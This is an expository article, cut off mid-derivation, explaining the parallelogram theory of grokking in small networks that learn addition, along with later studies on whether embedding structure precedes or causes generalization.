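# Parallelogram structure in embeddings and the effective theory of grokking

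## Grokking, the toy model and the meaning of a parallelogram

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples, keeps giving wrong answers to new ones for a long time, and then begins to answer them correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues reported and named the pattern in *Grokking* (January 2022), after seeing it in small networks learning arithmetic. Later that year, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). They argued that such a network generalizes when the vectors representing the numbers settle into a regular arrangement built of parallelograms. Their account is most exact for a very small network that adds whole numbers, and a reader can work through much of it by hand.

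### Fitting first, generalizing later

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Researchers train the network on some of their examples, the training set, and hold back the rest as a validation set. A network with enough weights can memorize the training answers, so only its accuracy on the validation set shows whether it has learned the rule behind them. Researchers usually stop training once validation results stop improving.

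Power and colleagues worked with tables of equations of the form $a \circ b = c$, where $\circ$ is an operation on two inputs. They trained a network on a random portion of each table and had it predict the rest. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 11 + 2 = 1 modulo 12. The network received each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 is larger than 4 or next to 6.

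In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy hardly moved for the first 100,000 steps and approached the same level only near step one million. The team made the discovery partly by luck, when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024).

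The million-step run is an extreme case that Power and colleagues set up to show how late generalization can begin. They left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, though most of their other experiments included it. When they compared training methods on a table of permutations of five objects, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the alternatives.

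Generalization also depended heavily on the size of the training set. On the permutation table, with 25 to 30% of the equations in the training set, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations tended to rise together. On some tables, the network never generalized within the allotted steps. One was $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, where it failed even with 95% of the equations in the training set.

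Liu and colleagues asked three questions about these results. Why do the networks generalize at all, when memorizing the answers would fit the training data just as well? Why does the time needed to generalize diverge as the training set shrinks toward a critical size? When does generalization come late? Their answers all involve the network's internal representation of the numbers. In their account, a well-structured representation makes generalization possible, the critical size is the smallest amount of data that can determine such a structure, and poorly chosen training settings delay generalization.

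The geometry that Liu and colleagues describe cannot explain every case of grokking, because the delay can occur without it. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that the whole sequence of early fitting, long failure to generalize and eventual success can occur in ridge regression, a linear model that has no symbols to arrange. As of August 2026, the field still had no unified explanation of grokking, according to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026). The geometry might explain the narrower question of how a network trained on only some of the sums gets the others right.

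### The toy model

Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights besides those that represent the symbols. Liu and colleagues built something much simpler. In their toy model each number $k$ has an embedding $\mathbf{E}_k$, a vector of trainable values, which one can picture as a point in space. The points start in random positions, and training moves them. Given two numbers, the model adds their embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns this one vector into an answer:

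$$(a,b) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b).$$

The main task is ordinary addition of two numbers, each from 0 to $p-1$. Since $a+b$ and $b+a$ count as the same example, the complete dataset has $p(p+1)/2$ examples. For $p = 10$, there are 55 examples and 19 different sums, from 0 to 18.

The definitions and theory of Liu and colleagues concern ordinary addition, where the numbers can lie at even intervals along a straight line. The original experiments used modular addition, where counting upward leads back to the start, as on a clock. Distinct, evenly spaced points on a line cannot reproduce this, and networks that learn modular addition tend to place the numbers on a circle instead.

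The toy model was trained on two kinds of target. In the regression version, each sum $c$ has its own fixed random vector $\mathbf{Y}_c$, which the decoder must reproduce. In the classification version, each sum is a separate class, and the decoder must pick the right one. Neither target encodes numerical order. The random vector for 14 isn't systematically closer to the vector for 15 than to any other, and the class labels have no order. The training examples show only which pairs share an answer, so if a number line appears among the embeddings, it has to come from those shared answers.

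Adding the two embeddings discards their order, which suits any commutative operation, one for which $a \circ b = b \circ a$. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that a function of inputs from a countable collection ignores their order exactly when it can be written as $\rho\left(\sum_x \phi(x)\right)$ for suitable functions $\phi$ and $\rho$. Here $\phi$ corresponds to the embedding and $\rho$ to the decoder. The operation itself need not be addition. For example, multiplication of positive numbers satisfies $xy = \exp(\ln x + \ln y)$, so the logarithm can serve as the embedding and the exponential as the decoder. For non-commutative operations, such as performing one permutation after another, Liu and colleagues replace each vector with a trainable matrix and the sum with a matrix product, which depends on order.

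The theorem guarantees that a suitable embedding and decoder exist, but not that training will find ones that generalize. A network that only memorizes can fit the same formula. If the ten embeddings are at random positions, the 55 pairs almost surely have 55 different vector sums, and a flexible decoder can map each training pair to the right answer separately. Its output for any other pair could then be anything. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain why the network generalizes, but it narrows the possible explanations. The decoder receives only the vector sum of each pair, so what matters is which pairs have the same sum.

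A network in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) still uses this design, summing two embeddings for addition modulo 113.

### What a parallelogram is, and why it helps

Liu and colleagues define a parallelogram as four numbers $(i, j, m, n)$ whose embeddings satisfy

$$|(\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j) - (\mathbf{E}_m + \mathbf{E}_n)| < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance for numerical error. In derivations they set it to zero, and the condition becomes $\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j = \mathbf{E}_m + \mathbf{E}_n$. Halving both sides shows where the name comes from. The midpoint between $i$ and $j$ is also the midpoint between $m$ and $n$, so the two connecting segments bisect each other, as the diagonals of a parallelogram do. The figure can be flat. It is flat whenever the four points lie on one line, and a number may also appear twice: $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_2 = 2\mathbf{E}_1$ says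 that the point for 1 lies halfway between the points for 0 and 2.

The paper's Proposition 1 links this definition to arithmetic by showing that when the training loss is zero, any parallelogram $(i, j, m, n)$ satisfies $i + j = m + n$. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the four numbers form a parallelogram but the sums $i + j$ and $m + n$ differ. The decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, so it gives the same output. Zero training loss means that outputs equal their targets, so $\mathbf{Y}_{i+j}$ and $\mathbf{Y}_{m+n}$ would have to be equal. But different sums have different targets, by construction in classification and with probability one when the targets are independent random vectors.

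That proof covers only parallelograms whose two pairs are both in the training set, because zero training loss fixes the decoder's output only for training pairs. Suppose 6 + 7 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. The embeddings could then make $\mathbf{E}_5 + \mathbf{E}_9$ equal to $\mathbf{E}_6 + \mathbf{E}_7$ without raising the training loss, and the network would answer 13 for 5 + 9. Liu and colleagues state the proposition without this restriction, but their later measurements are unaffected because they include only parallelograms whose two pairs have the same sum.

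Such a coincidence can also help the network, as the paper's own example shows. Let 6 + 8 be in the training set and 5 + 9 in the validation set. The network has fitted its training data, so $\mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_6 + \mathbf{E}_8) = \mathbf{Y}_{14}$. Now suppose that 5, 9, 6 and 8 form a parallelogram, with $\mathbf{E}_5 + \mathbf{E}_9 = \mathbf{E}_6 + \mathbf{E}_8$. The decoder then receives the same vector for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8 and outputs $\mathbf{Y}_{14}$, which is correct even though 5 + 9 was not in the training set. The decoder doesn't have to compute addition for this. It could be a pure lookup table, because the embeddings turn 5 + 9 into an input for which it already has an output. If 4 + 10 and 7 + 7 map to the same point, the same stored output is correct for them too.

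### The parallelogram of word analogies

The equation appeared earlier in the study of word meaning. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that solving an analogy amounts to completing a parallelogram in a space of concepts, as Liu, Marjieh and colleagues recount in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026). The standard illustration appears in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Rearranging gives $\mathbf{E}_{\text{king}} + \mathbf{E}_{\text{woman}} \approx \mathbf{E}_{\text{man}} + \mathbf{E}_{\text{queen}}$, the same relation as for 5, 9, 6 and 8.

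The cause is different here, because word vectors of this sort reflect how often words occur near one another in text, and no training label specifies that "king" plus "woman" should equal "man" plus "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the pattern from a model in which each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. The model also accounts for an earlier observation that the analogy survives even when researchers delete from the text all the word pairs that exemplify it.

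In the toy model, the parallelogram relation comes from the labels. The examples 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 have the same target, so if the decoder always maps different points to different targets, the model can fit both examples only if their embedding sums are equal. Without the shared target, the sums need not be equal unless other examples imply it.

The tests also differ in strictness. An analogy counts as solved if "queen" is the nearest word, but it is often nearest only because the test excludes the three input words, a weakness that Liu, Marjieh and colleagues describe. The arithmetic definition requires two sums to agree within a fixed tolerance. A regular shape among embeddings does not by itself indicate arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle that calendar months form in language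 models, and the smooth curve that historical years form, to regularities in word statistics.

### From single parallelograms to a straight line

To grade a whole set of embeddings, Liu and colleagues compare the parallelograms it contains with those that addition allows. Let $P_0$ be the set of all quadruples built from the complete dataset with $i + j = m + n$, and let $P(\mathbf{R})$ be the subset that the embeddings $\mathbf{R} = [\mathbf{E}_0, \ldots, \mathbf{E}_{p-1}]$ actually form, within the tolerance $\delta$. The representation quality index, or RQI, is the ratio

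$$\mathrm{RQI}(\mathbf{R}) = \frac{|P(\mathbf{R})|}{|P_0|},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. The count leaves out trivial cases that match a pair with itself. For the numbers 0 to 3 just three parallelograms remain: $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_2 = 2\mathbf{E}_1$, $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_3 = \mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_2$ and $\mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_3 = 2\mathbf{E}_2$. The same count for $p = 10$ gives 70, so embeddings that form 35 of them have an RQI of 0.5. Randomly placed embeddings have an RQI of 0 with high probability.

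At the other end of the scale stands the linear representation, in which the embeddings lie evenly spaced along a line:

$$\mathbf{E}_k = \mathbf{a} + k\mathbf{b}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is the position of zero and $\mathbf{b}$ is the step from each number to the next. For any pair, $\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j = 2\mathbf{a} + (i+j)\mathbf{b}$, which depends only on the sum $i + j$. Every permissible parallelogram is therefore present, and the RQI is 1. Conversely, if every permissible parallelogram is present at zero tolerance, then $\mathbf{E}_{k-1} + \mathbf{E}_{k+1} = 2\mathbf{E}_k$ for each number $k$ between the two ends, so all the steps are equal and the points form an evenly spaced line.

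In the degenerate case $\mathbf{b} = 0$, all the embeddings sit at a single point, and the RQI is still 1 even though the decoder cannot tell any two pairs apart. Proposition 1 excludes this case for a network that has fitted a training set with at least two different sums. If the embeddings lie on a line with $\mathbf{b} \neq 0$ and $p = 10$, one training example for each of the 19 sums would be enough to answer all 55 pairs. But no two of these examples have the same sum, so their labels would not help pull the embeddings into a line.

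## Whether structure and generalization arrive together

A trained network's embeddings often end up between a random arrangement and a perfect line, with only some of the parallelograms that addition allows. Liu and colleagues used the parallelograms present to calculate how many sums a network should get right, then compared that number with how many it did get right.

### Predicted accuracy in the toy model

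The calculation treats a sum as answerable if it is in the training set or forms a parallelogram with a sum that is. Let $D$ be the training set, $D_0$ the complete dataset and $P(\mathbf{R})$ the set of parallelograms that the embeddings form. The answerable sums are

$$\overline{D} = D \cup \{(i,j) : (i,j,m,n) \in P(\mathbf{R}) \text{ for some } (m,n) \in D\},$$

and the predicted accuracy is $|\overline{D}|/|D_0|$. Suppose a network trains on 30 of the 55 sums for $p = 10$, and parallelograms link 15 of the other 25 to a training example. The predicted accuracy is then 45/55, or about 82%.

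Liu and colleagues ran this comparison for $p = 10$ with one-dimensional embeddings, over a range of training fractions and many random initializations. Predicted and measured accuracy agreed well, but part of the agreement is automatic because both are computed over the complete dataset, including the training examples. A network that has fitted 80% of the sums scores at least 80% on both, and only the accuracy above that floor depends on the parallelograms. The comparison also uses the embeddings after training, so it can't show when the structure appeared.

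The agreement need not hold when embeddings have many dimensions, as the paper acknowledges. If the numbers are evenly spaced along the first dimension and scattered at random along the others, hardly any two embedding sums match in every dimension, so the RQI is close to 0 and the predicted accuracy is barely above the training fraction. The network can still answer every sum correctly if its decoder doesn't use the scattered dimensions.

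A second limit appeared with $S_3$, the group of permutations of three objects, which has six elements and so 36 ordered pairs. Here each embedding is a 3 × 3 matrix, and a parallelogram consists of two matrix products that match within the tolerance. Predicted accuracy was only a lower bound on measured accuracy, so Liu and colleagues inferred that the model must also generalize by some other mechanism. The first limit may partly explain the second, since a product of two such matrices has nine entries and the decoder could ignore some of them.

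### The circle in a transformer

Liu and colleagues' evidence on timing comes from a larger network, a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 with a 256-dimensional embedding for each number. They viewed the embeddings using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction with the next-largest spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions, or components, gives the two-dimensional picture that preserves the most spread.

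While the network fitted its training set without generalizing, neither the picture nor a second visualization, made with t-SNE, showed any structure. By the time the network generalized perfectly, the 53 points had formed a circle. The paper notes that no visualization method is certain to reveal structure that exists, so an unstructured picture is only weak evidence that there is none.

They also tracked how many dimensions the embeddings effectively occupied. If $\sigma_i$ is the fraction of the total variance along component $i$, the effective dimension is

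$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \sigma_i \ln \sigma_i\Big).$$

The effective dimension equals $n$ when the variance is shared equally among $n$ components, so a circle alone would give 2. Over 100 seeds, it rose until the network generalized and dropped sharply only afterwards. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with their view that a network generalizes when it discovers a low-dimensional structure. But the order fits poorly with a strict reading of that view, because the circle came to dominate the embeddings after the network had begun to answer correctly.

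The network may have used the circle before it became the dominant structure in the embeddings. Liu and colleagues computed the principal components of the embeddings at the end of training, projected the embeddings onto the first few of these and measured accuracy again. A few final components were enough for 99% accuracy, and they worked better than the components with the largest variance at the time of measurement. The directions that matter for the answer are therefore not always the ones with the largest variance, so PCA can miss a structure that the network already uses.

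Even the random starting embeddings showed much of the later arrangement when projected onto the principal components of the final embeddings. Liu and colleagues relate this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialized network already contains the small part that training will come to rely on. Some of the effect would be expected anyway, because 53 random points in 256 dimensions will show almost any pattern, including a circle, along some pair of directions, and this analysis chose its directions using the trained embeddings.

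### Parallelograms on a circle

The account of why structure helps relied on parallelograms, and a circle has a problem with those. Place each number $k$ at the angle $2\pi k/p$ on a circle of radius 1. The sum of two embeddings is then

$$\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j = 2\cos\frac{\pi(i-j)}{p}\left(\cos\frac{\pi(i+j)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi(i+j)}{p}\right).$$

The length of this vector is $2|\cos(\pi(i-j)/p)|$, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If the sums of two pairs have the same remainder modulo $p$, the sums are equal or differ by $p$. A difference of $p$ reverses the direction in the formula, so both vectors still lie on one line through the origin, but at different points. For $p = 53$, the sums 5 + 9, 6 + 8 and 20 + 47 all have remainder 14, but the corresponding vectors have lengths of about 1.94, 1.99 and 0.06.

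When $p$ is odd, $p$ evenly spaced points on a circle form no exact parallelograms, apart from the trivial ones that match a pair with itself. A parallelogram needs two pairs with the same midpoint. Two different chords of a circle share a midpoint only when both are diameters, and when $p$ is odd, no two of the points are opposite each other. When $p$ is even, there are parallelograms, but they are harmful because they match pairs with different sums. On a 12-hour clock face, 0 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 have different answers.

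So the circle that accompanies perfect generalization would score an RQI of 0. It still contains the information needed for the answer, because doubling the angle of the line gives $2\pi(i+j)/p$, the answer's angle on the circle. The decoder has to do more than in ordinary addition, because it must map a whole line, rather than a single point, to each answer.

Liu and colleagues anticipated the difficulty. When they trained a toy model on modular addition, the decoder divided the plane into regions like pizza slices, with one answer throughout each slice. They suggested measuring distance by the decoder's response, so that two sums in the same slice count as close and the pairs that produced them count as a parallelogram. This keeps the term applicable but weakens the claim, because if two sums are close only in the sense that the decoder gives them the same answer, parallelograms cannot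 also explain or predict which answers the network gets right. A useful version of the claim would need a distance that researchers could measure without using the decoder's answers.

The pizza gave its name to one of two algorithms that Zhong, Liu and colleagues described in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, set out both. A pizza network adds the two embeddings, as the toy model does, and gets the vectors calculated above. A clock network multiplies their components in such a way that the angles add up, giving

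$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(i+j)}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi(i+j)}{p}\right).$$

In a clock, all pairs whose sums have the same remainder map to a single point, much as 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 do on the number line. But they reach that point through a multiplication, so the embeddings form no parallelograms.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the clock occurs in practice. They trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59 and also examined models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In supposed clocks and pizzas alike, the first layer after the embeddings formed the same filled disc, which results from adding two points on a circle. Two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variance within a group of related neurons. These neurons responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle, which fits the length formula. Another design, which received the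 two embeddings side by side instead of adding or mixing them first, produced a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the two inputs separate. If they are right, the toy model's vector addition carries over to common networks for modular arithmetic better than its parallelograms do.

### Which comes first

Liu and colleagues wrote that perfect generalization "coincides with" the appearance of the circle. Later studies examined the order of events more closely, each with its own measure, and reached different conclusions.

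Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned modular addition. They divided its training into memorization, the formation of a circuit that computes the answer, and a cleanup that removes what the network had memorized. The circuit grew well before accuracy on held-out examples (test accuracy) jumped. Their evidence came largely from the network's outputs, which they split into waves of different frequencies to isolate the few that the final algorithm uses. This early growth may be harder to see in accuracy than in finer measures. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, applied a version of this analysis to one of their own runs and found that accuracy computed from the isolated frequencies closely tracked ordinary test accuracy.

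Embeddings can also show early signs of grokking. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a small network on addition modulo 53 and measured the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, or how closely they point in the same direction. After 300 passes through the training data, when training accuracy reached its maximum, faint diagonal bands appeared in the table of similarities. Such bands mean that the similarity of two numbers' embeddings has started to depend on the difference between the numbers, as it would if the embeddings lay on a circle. The bands were clearer after 450 passes, when test accuracy was starting to rise. Salah and Yevick conclude that the pattern can forecast grokking, although their evidence for the order of events comes from snapshots at four points in training.

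Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about visible geometry. They measured how much a network's predictions differed between inputs that must have the same answer, such as $x + y$ and $y + x$, or $(x + y) + z$ and $x + (y + z)$. In a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, these differences shrank as test accuracy rose. The circular arrangement of the embeddings usually became visible later, once they occupied fewer dimensions. Across 20 runs per task, small symmetry violations reliably went with perfect test accuracy.

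That last result is partly true by construction. A network that answers every sum correctly and confidently gives the same prediction for $x + y$ and $y + x$, so its violations must be small. The delay before the circle became visible is more informative, and it agrees with the fall in effective dimension that Liu and colleagues observed after generalization.

Tang and colleagues measured the delay using persistent homology, which links points at increasing distances and records which loops form and how long they last before filling in. A large circle produces one long-lasting loop. In their transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the corresponding changes in the shape of the embeddings. They saved the networks only every 500 steps, so the lag spans just two checkpoints. In networks without attention, the component of a transformer that mixes information between inputs,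 the lag was close to zero. When they shuffled 20% or more of the training labels, the transformers no longer generalized and the link between shape and accuracy largely disappeared. Long training alone therefore doesn't produce the shape, but the link between shape and accuracy is still only a correlation.

These timings are compatible if a useful structure first forms in a few directions, is obscured there by leftover variation from the random start, and dominates only as that variation shrinks. Similarity bands and isolated frequencies could reveal the structure early, whereas PCA plots, effective dimension and long-lasting loops would reveal it later. The better performance of the final principal components supports this reading. None of these studies has tested it directly by tracking all the measures through the same runs.

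The output layer may organize before the embeddings do. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue for the order output weights, embeddings, generalization. Their main step concerns the gradient, the signal that tells each part of a network how to change. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the vector entering the last layer and $W$ the matrix whose columns are the weight vectors for the possible answers. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ is

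$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,\ell = \frac{1}{\tau}\,W(\mathbf{q} - \boldsymbol{\delta}_y),$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ lists the predicted probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_y$ has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, and $\tau$ is a constant. This gradient is a combination of the columns of $W$. If the columns all lie in one plane, the signal that travels back to the embeddings moves them only within a corresponding plane, and weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. The argument assumes that the output weights have already flattened into a plane and that $\mathbf{h}$ depends roughly linearly on the sum of the two embeddings. It shows how organized output weights would organize the embeddings. For the claim that real networks follow this order, Tan and colleagues rely on earlier studies and offer no measurements over time of their own.

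### From correlation to cause

Correct answers follow logically from parallelograms in the toy model, but in larger networks, only experiments that alter the embeddings can establish that parallelograms play a causal role.

Salah and Yevick held the embeddings at their random starting values while the rest of the network trained. The similarity bands never formed, and the network did not grok. This is good evidence that the embeddings in that network had to change for it to grok, but weaker evidence that they had to take on a particular structure, because freezing them ruled out every arrangement except the initial random one.

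Hwang and Park intervened more gently, by adding penalties to the loss. Some penalties favored simple geometry, either embeddings that occupy few directions or representations that vary smoothly, and these sped up generalization compared with ordinary training. Penalties for violating symmetry sped it up more, cutting the time to generalize by a factor of up to 100 in a network trained without weight decay. Hwang and Park take this to support the view that symmetry drives generalization and geometry stabilizes the result.

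The comparison is not quite even, because the symmetry penalties give the network extra information about the task. If $x + y$ is in the training set and $y + x$ is not, a penalty for treating them differently in effect passes the label from one to the other. The geometric penalties push toward simplicity in general, without adding such information or specifying a circle. That they help at all suggests that geometry contributes to generalization and does not merely follow it. Tang and colleagues cite a similar intervention by Yıldırım (2026), who shortened the delay by constraining a network's representations to a sphere.

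But generalization probably doesn't require a clean circle in the embeddings. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with 11,856 weights and 16-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 7 and modulo 10, using 42 models for each. Some models generalized, which Ootani defined as reaching at least 70% accuracy on held-out sums, but the embeddings formed no clean circle. Accuracy had essentially no correlation with how strongly the embeddings concentrated on a single frequency, as they would if they formed a circle. The better models' outputs were more periodic, but Ootani points out that this is partly true by definition, since correct answers to a periodic task are periodic.

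Some simpler structure may still have been present. For modulus 10, the embeddings of the more accurate models tended to occupy fewer dimensions, but this was not the case for modulus 7. Both comparisons are lopsided, since 39 of 42 models generalized for modulus 7 and only 5 of 42 did for modulus 10. Ootani examined only the trained models, so the experiment cannot show whether any structure appeared before or after generalization.

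## How much data fixes the structure, and how fast it forms

Parallelograms let a network answer sums it has not seen, but that does not explain why training produces them. Liu and colleagues begin their explanation with an idealized network, which they use to work out how much data the embeddings need to form a straight line and how long that takes.

### Why shared answers pull embeddings together

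Liu and colleagues call a model ideal if it has zero training loss and an injective decoder, meaning one that never gives the same output for two different inputs. They show in Proposition 2 that if the training set of an ideal model contains two pairs $(i,j)$ and $(m,n)$ with the same sum, the embeddings of the four numbers form a parallelogram. Because the training loss is zero, the decoder outputs the right target for both pairs, and the target is the same because the sums are equal. Since the decoder is injective, its inputs for the two pairs, $\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j$ and $\mathbf{E}_m + \mathbf{E}_n$, must also be equal.

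The proposition relies mainly on the assumption that the decoder is injective. A network that memorizes 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 separately maps two different vectors to the same target, which an injective decoder cannot do. The proposition therefore rules out memorization by assumption and does not explain why training would avoid it. Real decoders have little reason to be injective, because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, so a region of inputs can share one answer. Zero training loss is a milder assumption, although the usual classification loss only approaches zero.

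For each training set, Liu and colleagues worked out every parallelogram an ideal model would form, including those that follow from others by adding and subtracting equations. Trained networks usually formed far fewer, even with settings chosen to help. In one test with $p = 4$, the training set would have forced an ideal model's embeddings onto a line, but the trained networks also produced every weaker arrangement. Networks formed more parallelograms when the embeddings' learning rate was ten times the decoder's than when the ratio was reversed. This fits the proof, since a slow decoder has less opportunity to learn separate routes to the same answer.

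The ideal model is thus an upper limit. Liu and colleagues assume that a network forms only the parallelograms its training set implies. They call this assumption the Alexander Principle and describe it as a belief, since a lucky starting position could violate it.

### A loss for the embeddings alone

To describe how the embeddings move, Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with an effective loss that leaves out the decoder. Let $P_0(D)$ contain the permissible parallelograms whose two pairs are both in the training set $D$. For each of these, $q = (i,j,m,n)$, let $\mathbf{g}_q$ be the difference between the sums $\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j$ and $\mathbf{E}_m + \mathbf{E}_n$, which is zero when the parallelogram closes. The effective loss is

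$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ell_0}{Z_0}, \qquad \ell_0 = \frac{1}{|P_0(D)|}\sum_{q\in P_0(D)} |\mathbf{g}_q|^2, \qquad Z_0 = \sum_k |\mathbf{E}_k|^2.$$

The theory applies to normalized embeddings, which are shifted to zero mean and rescaled, and assumes that they evolve by gradient descent on this loss.

The formula comes from a linear decoder, $\mathbf{r} \mapsto A\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b}$. Take two training pairs with the same label $\mathbf{y}$, whose embedding sums are $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}'$. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the first according to

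$$\frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt} = -\eta_x A^T(A\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{y}),$$

where $\eta_x$ is a learning rate, and it moves $\mathbf{r}'$ in the same way. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\frac{d(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}')}{dt} = -\eta_x A^T A(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}').$$

The two sums approach each other as if a spring connected them. If the decoder learns extremely slowly, $A$ stays near its random starting value. There, $A^TA$ is roughly the identity matrix, so the spring pulls equally in all directions. Averaging the energy of these springs over the training set gives $\ell_0$, up to a constant factor.

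This motivates the effective loss more than it derives it. In the same equations, sums with different labels also attract each other, while the difference between their labels pushes them apart. The effective loss keeps only the attraction between sums with the same label, so something else has to stop all the embeddings from collapsing together.

Minimizing $\ell_0$ alone would shrink every embedding toward zero, because halving them all cuts $\ell_0$ to a quarter. But halving them also cuts $Z_0$ to a quarter, so the ratio $\ell_{\text{eff}} = \ell_0/Z_0$ does not change. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient flow on $\ell_{\text{eff}}$ therefore keeps $Z_0$ constant, which prevents the embeddings from all shrinking to zero.

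They also state that the sum of the embeddings, $\mathbf{C} = \sum_k \mathbf{E}_k$, stays constant. This holds only if the embeddings are centred on zero. The full calculation gives

$$\frac{d\mathbf{C}}{dt} = \frac{2\ell_0}{Z_0^2}\,\mathbf{C},$$

and the proof in the paper's appendix drops the term on the right, which comes from differentiating $Z_0$. The slip does no harm to the theory, because normalized embeddings have $\mathbf{C} = 0$. Centring also rules out a collapse onto a single point away from zero.

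### Counting equations

The effective loss is zero when $\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j = \mathbf{E}_m + \mathbf{E}_n$ for every parallelogram in $P_0(D)$. These equations are linear and identical in every dimension of the embeddings, so it is enough to study one dimension with $p$ unknowns. An evenly spaced line satisfies all of them whatever its position and spacing, so the solutions have at least two degrees of freedom. If there are exactly two, every solution is an evenly spaced line, but if there are more, other arrangements satisfy the training set equally well.

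Finding the critical training fraction therefore requires no neural network. Liu and colleagues drew random training sets of different sizes and checked how often the equations left the line as the only solution. For $p = 10$, the probability rose sharply around a training fraction of 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs. They then trained networks and counted the steps until the RQI passed 0.95. This number also changed abruptly near 0.4. For the permutation group $S_3$, where deducing a new parallelogram takes three known ones instead of two, trained networks showed a similar transition near 0.5. The paper gives no formula for the threshold at other values of $p$.

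The same equations determine how fast the structure forms. Because $Z_0$ is constant, one matrix $\mathbf{H}$, the curvature of $\ell_0$ divided by $Z_0$, describes how the shape changes. Each eigenvector of $\mathbf{H}$ is a pattern of displacements that fades in proportion to $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifts and even spacing do not fade. The third-smallest, $\lambda_3$, is the rate at which the slowest departure from the line fades, and Liu and colleagues call it the grokking rate. If $\lambda_3 = 0$, some departure never fades and the data do not determine a line.

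After a time $1/\lambda_3$, the slowest departure has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7, and after $3/\lambda_3$ about 5% of it remains. In the paper's example for $p = 10$, the calculated and trained embeddings both settled into a line after about $3/\lambda_3$. With learning rate $\eta$, that time is $3/(\lambda_3\eta)$ training steps.

Above the threshold, $\lambda_3$ rises on average with the amount of data, so the line should form sooner, which matches the direction of Power and colleagues' results. Trained networks followed the predicted trend, but their step counts agreed with the theory only qualitatively. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between the effective loss and the real one. For a fixed $p$, there are only finitely many possible training sets, so the predicted time has a finite maximum and then jumps to infinity, rather than truly diverging.

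### Four numbers by hand

The theory is easy to check for $p = 4$, which has ten pairs, seven different sums and three parallelograms. If the training pairs are (0,2) and (1,1), both sum to 2, so $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_2 = 2\mathbf{E}_1$. The number 3 appears in no equation, so its embedding can be anywhere and $\lambda_3 = 0$.

Now add (0,3) and (1,2), which give $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_3 = \mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_2$. The step from 2 to 3 must equal the step from 0 to 1, which already equals the step from 1 to 2, so the points form an evenly spaced line. To find the rate, write the coefficients of the two equations as $v_1 = (1,-2,1,0)$ and $v_2 = (1,-1,-1,1)$. Then

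$$\mathbf{H} = \frac{1}{Z_0}\left(v_1v_1^T + v_2v_2^T\right),$$

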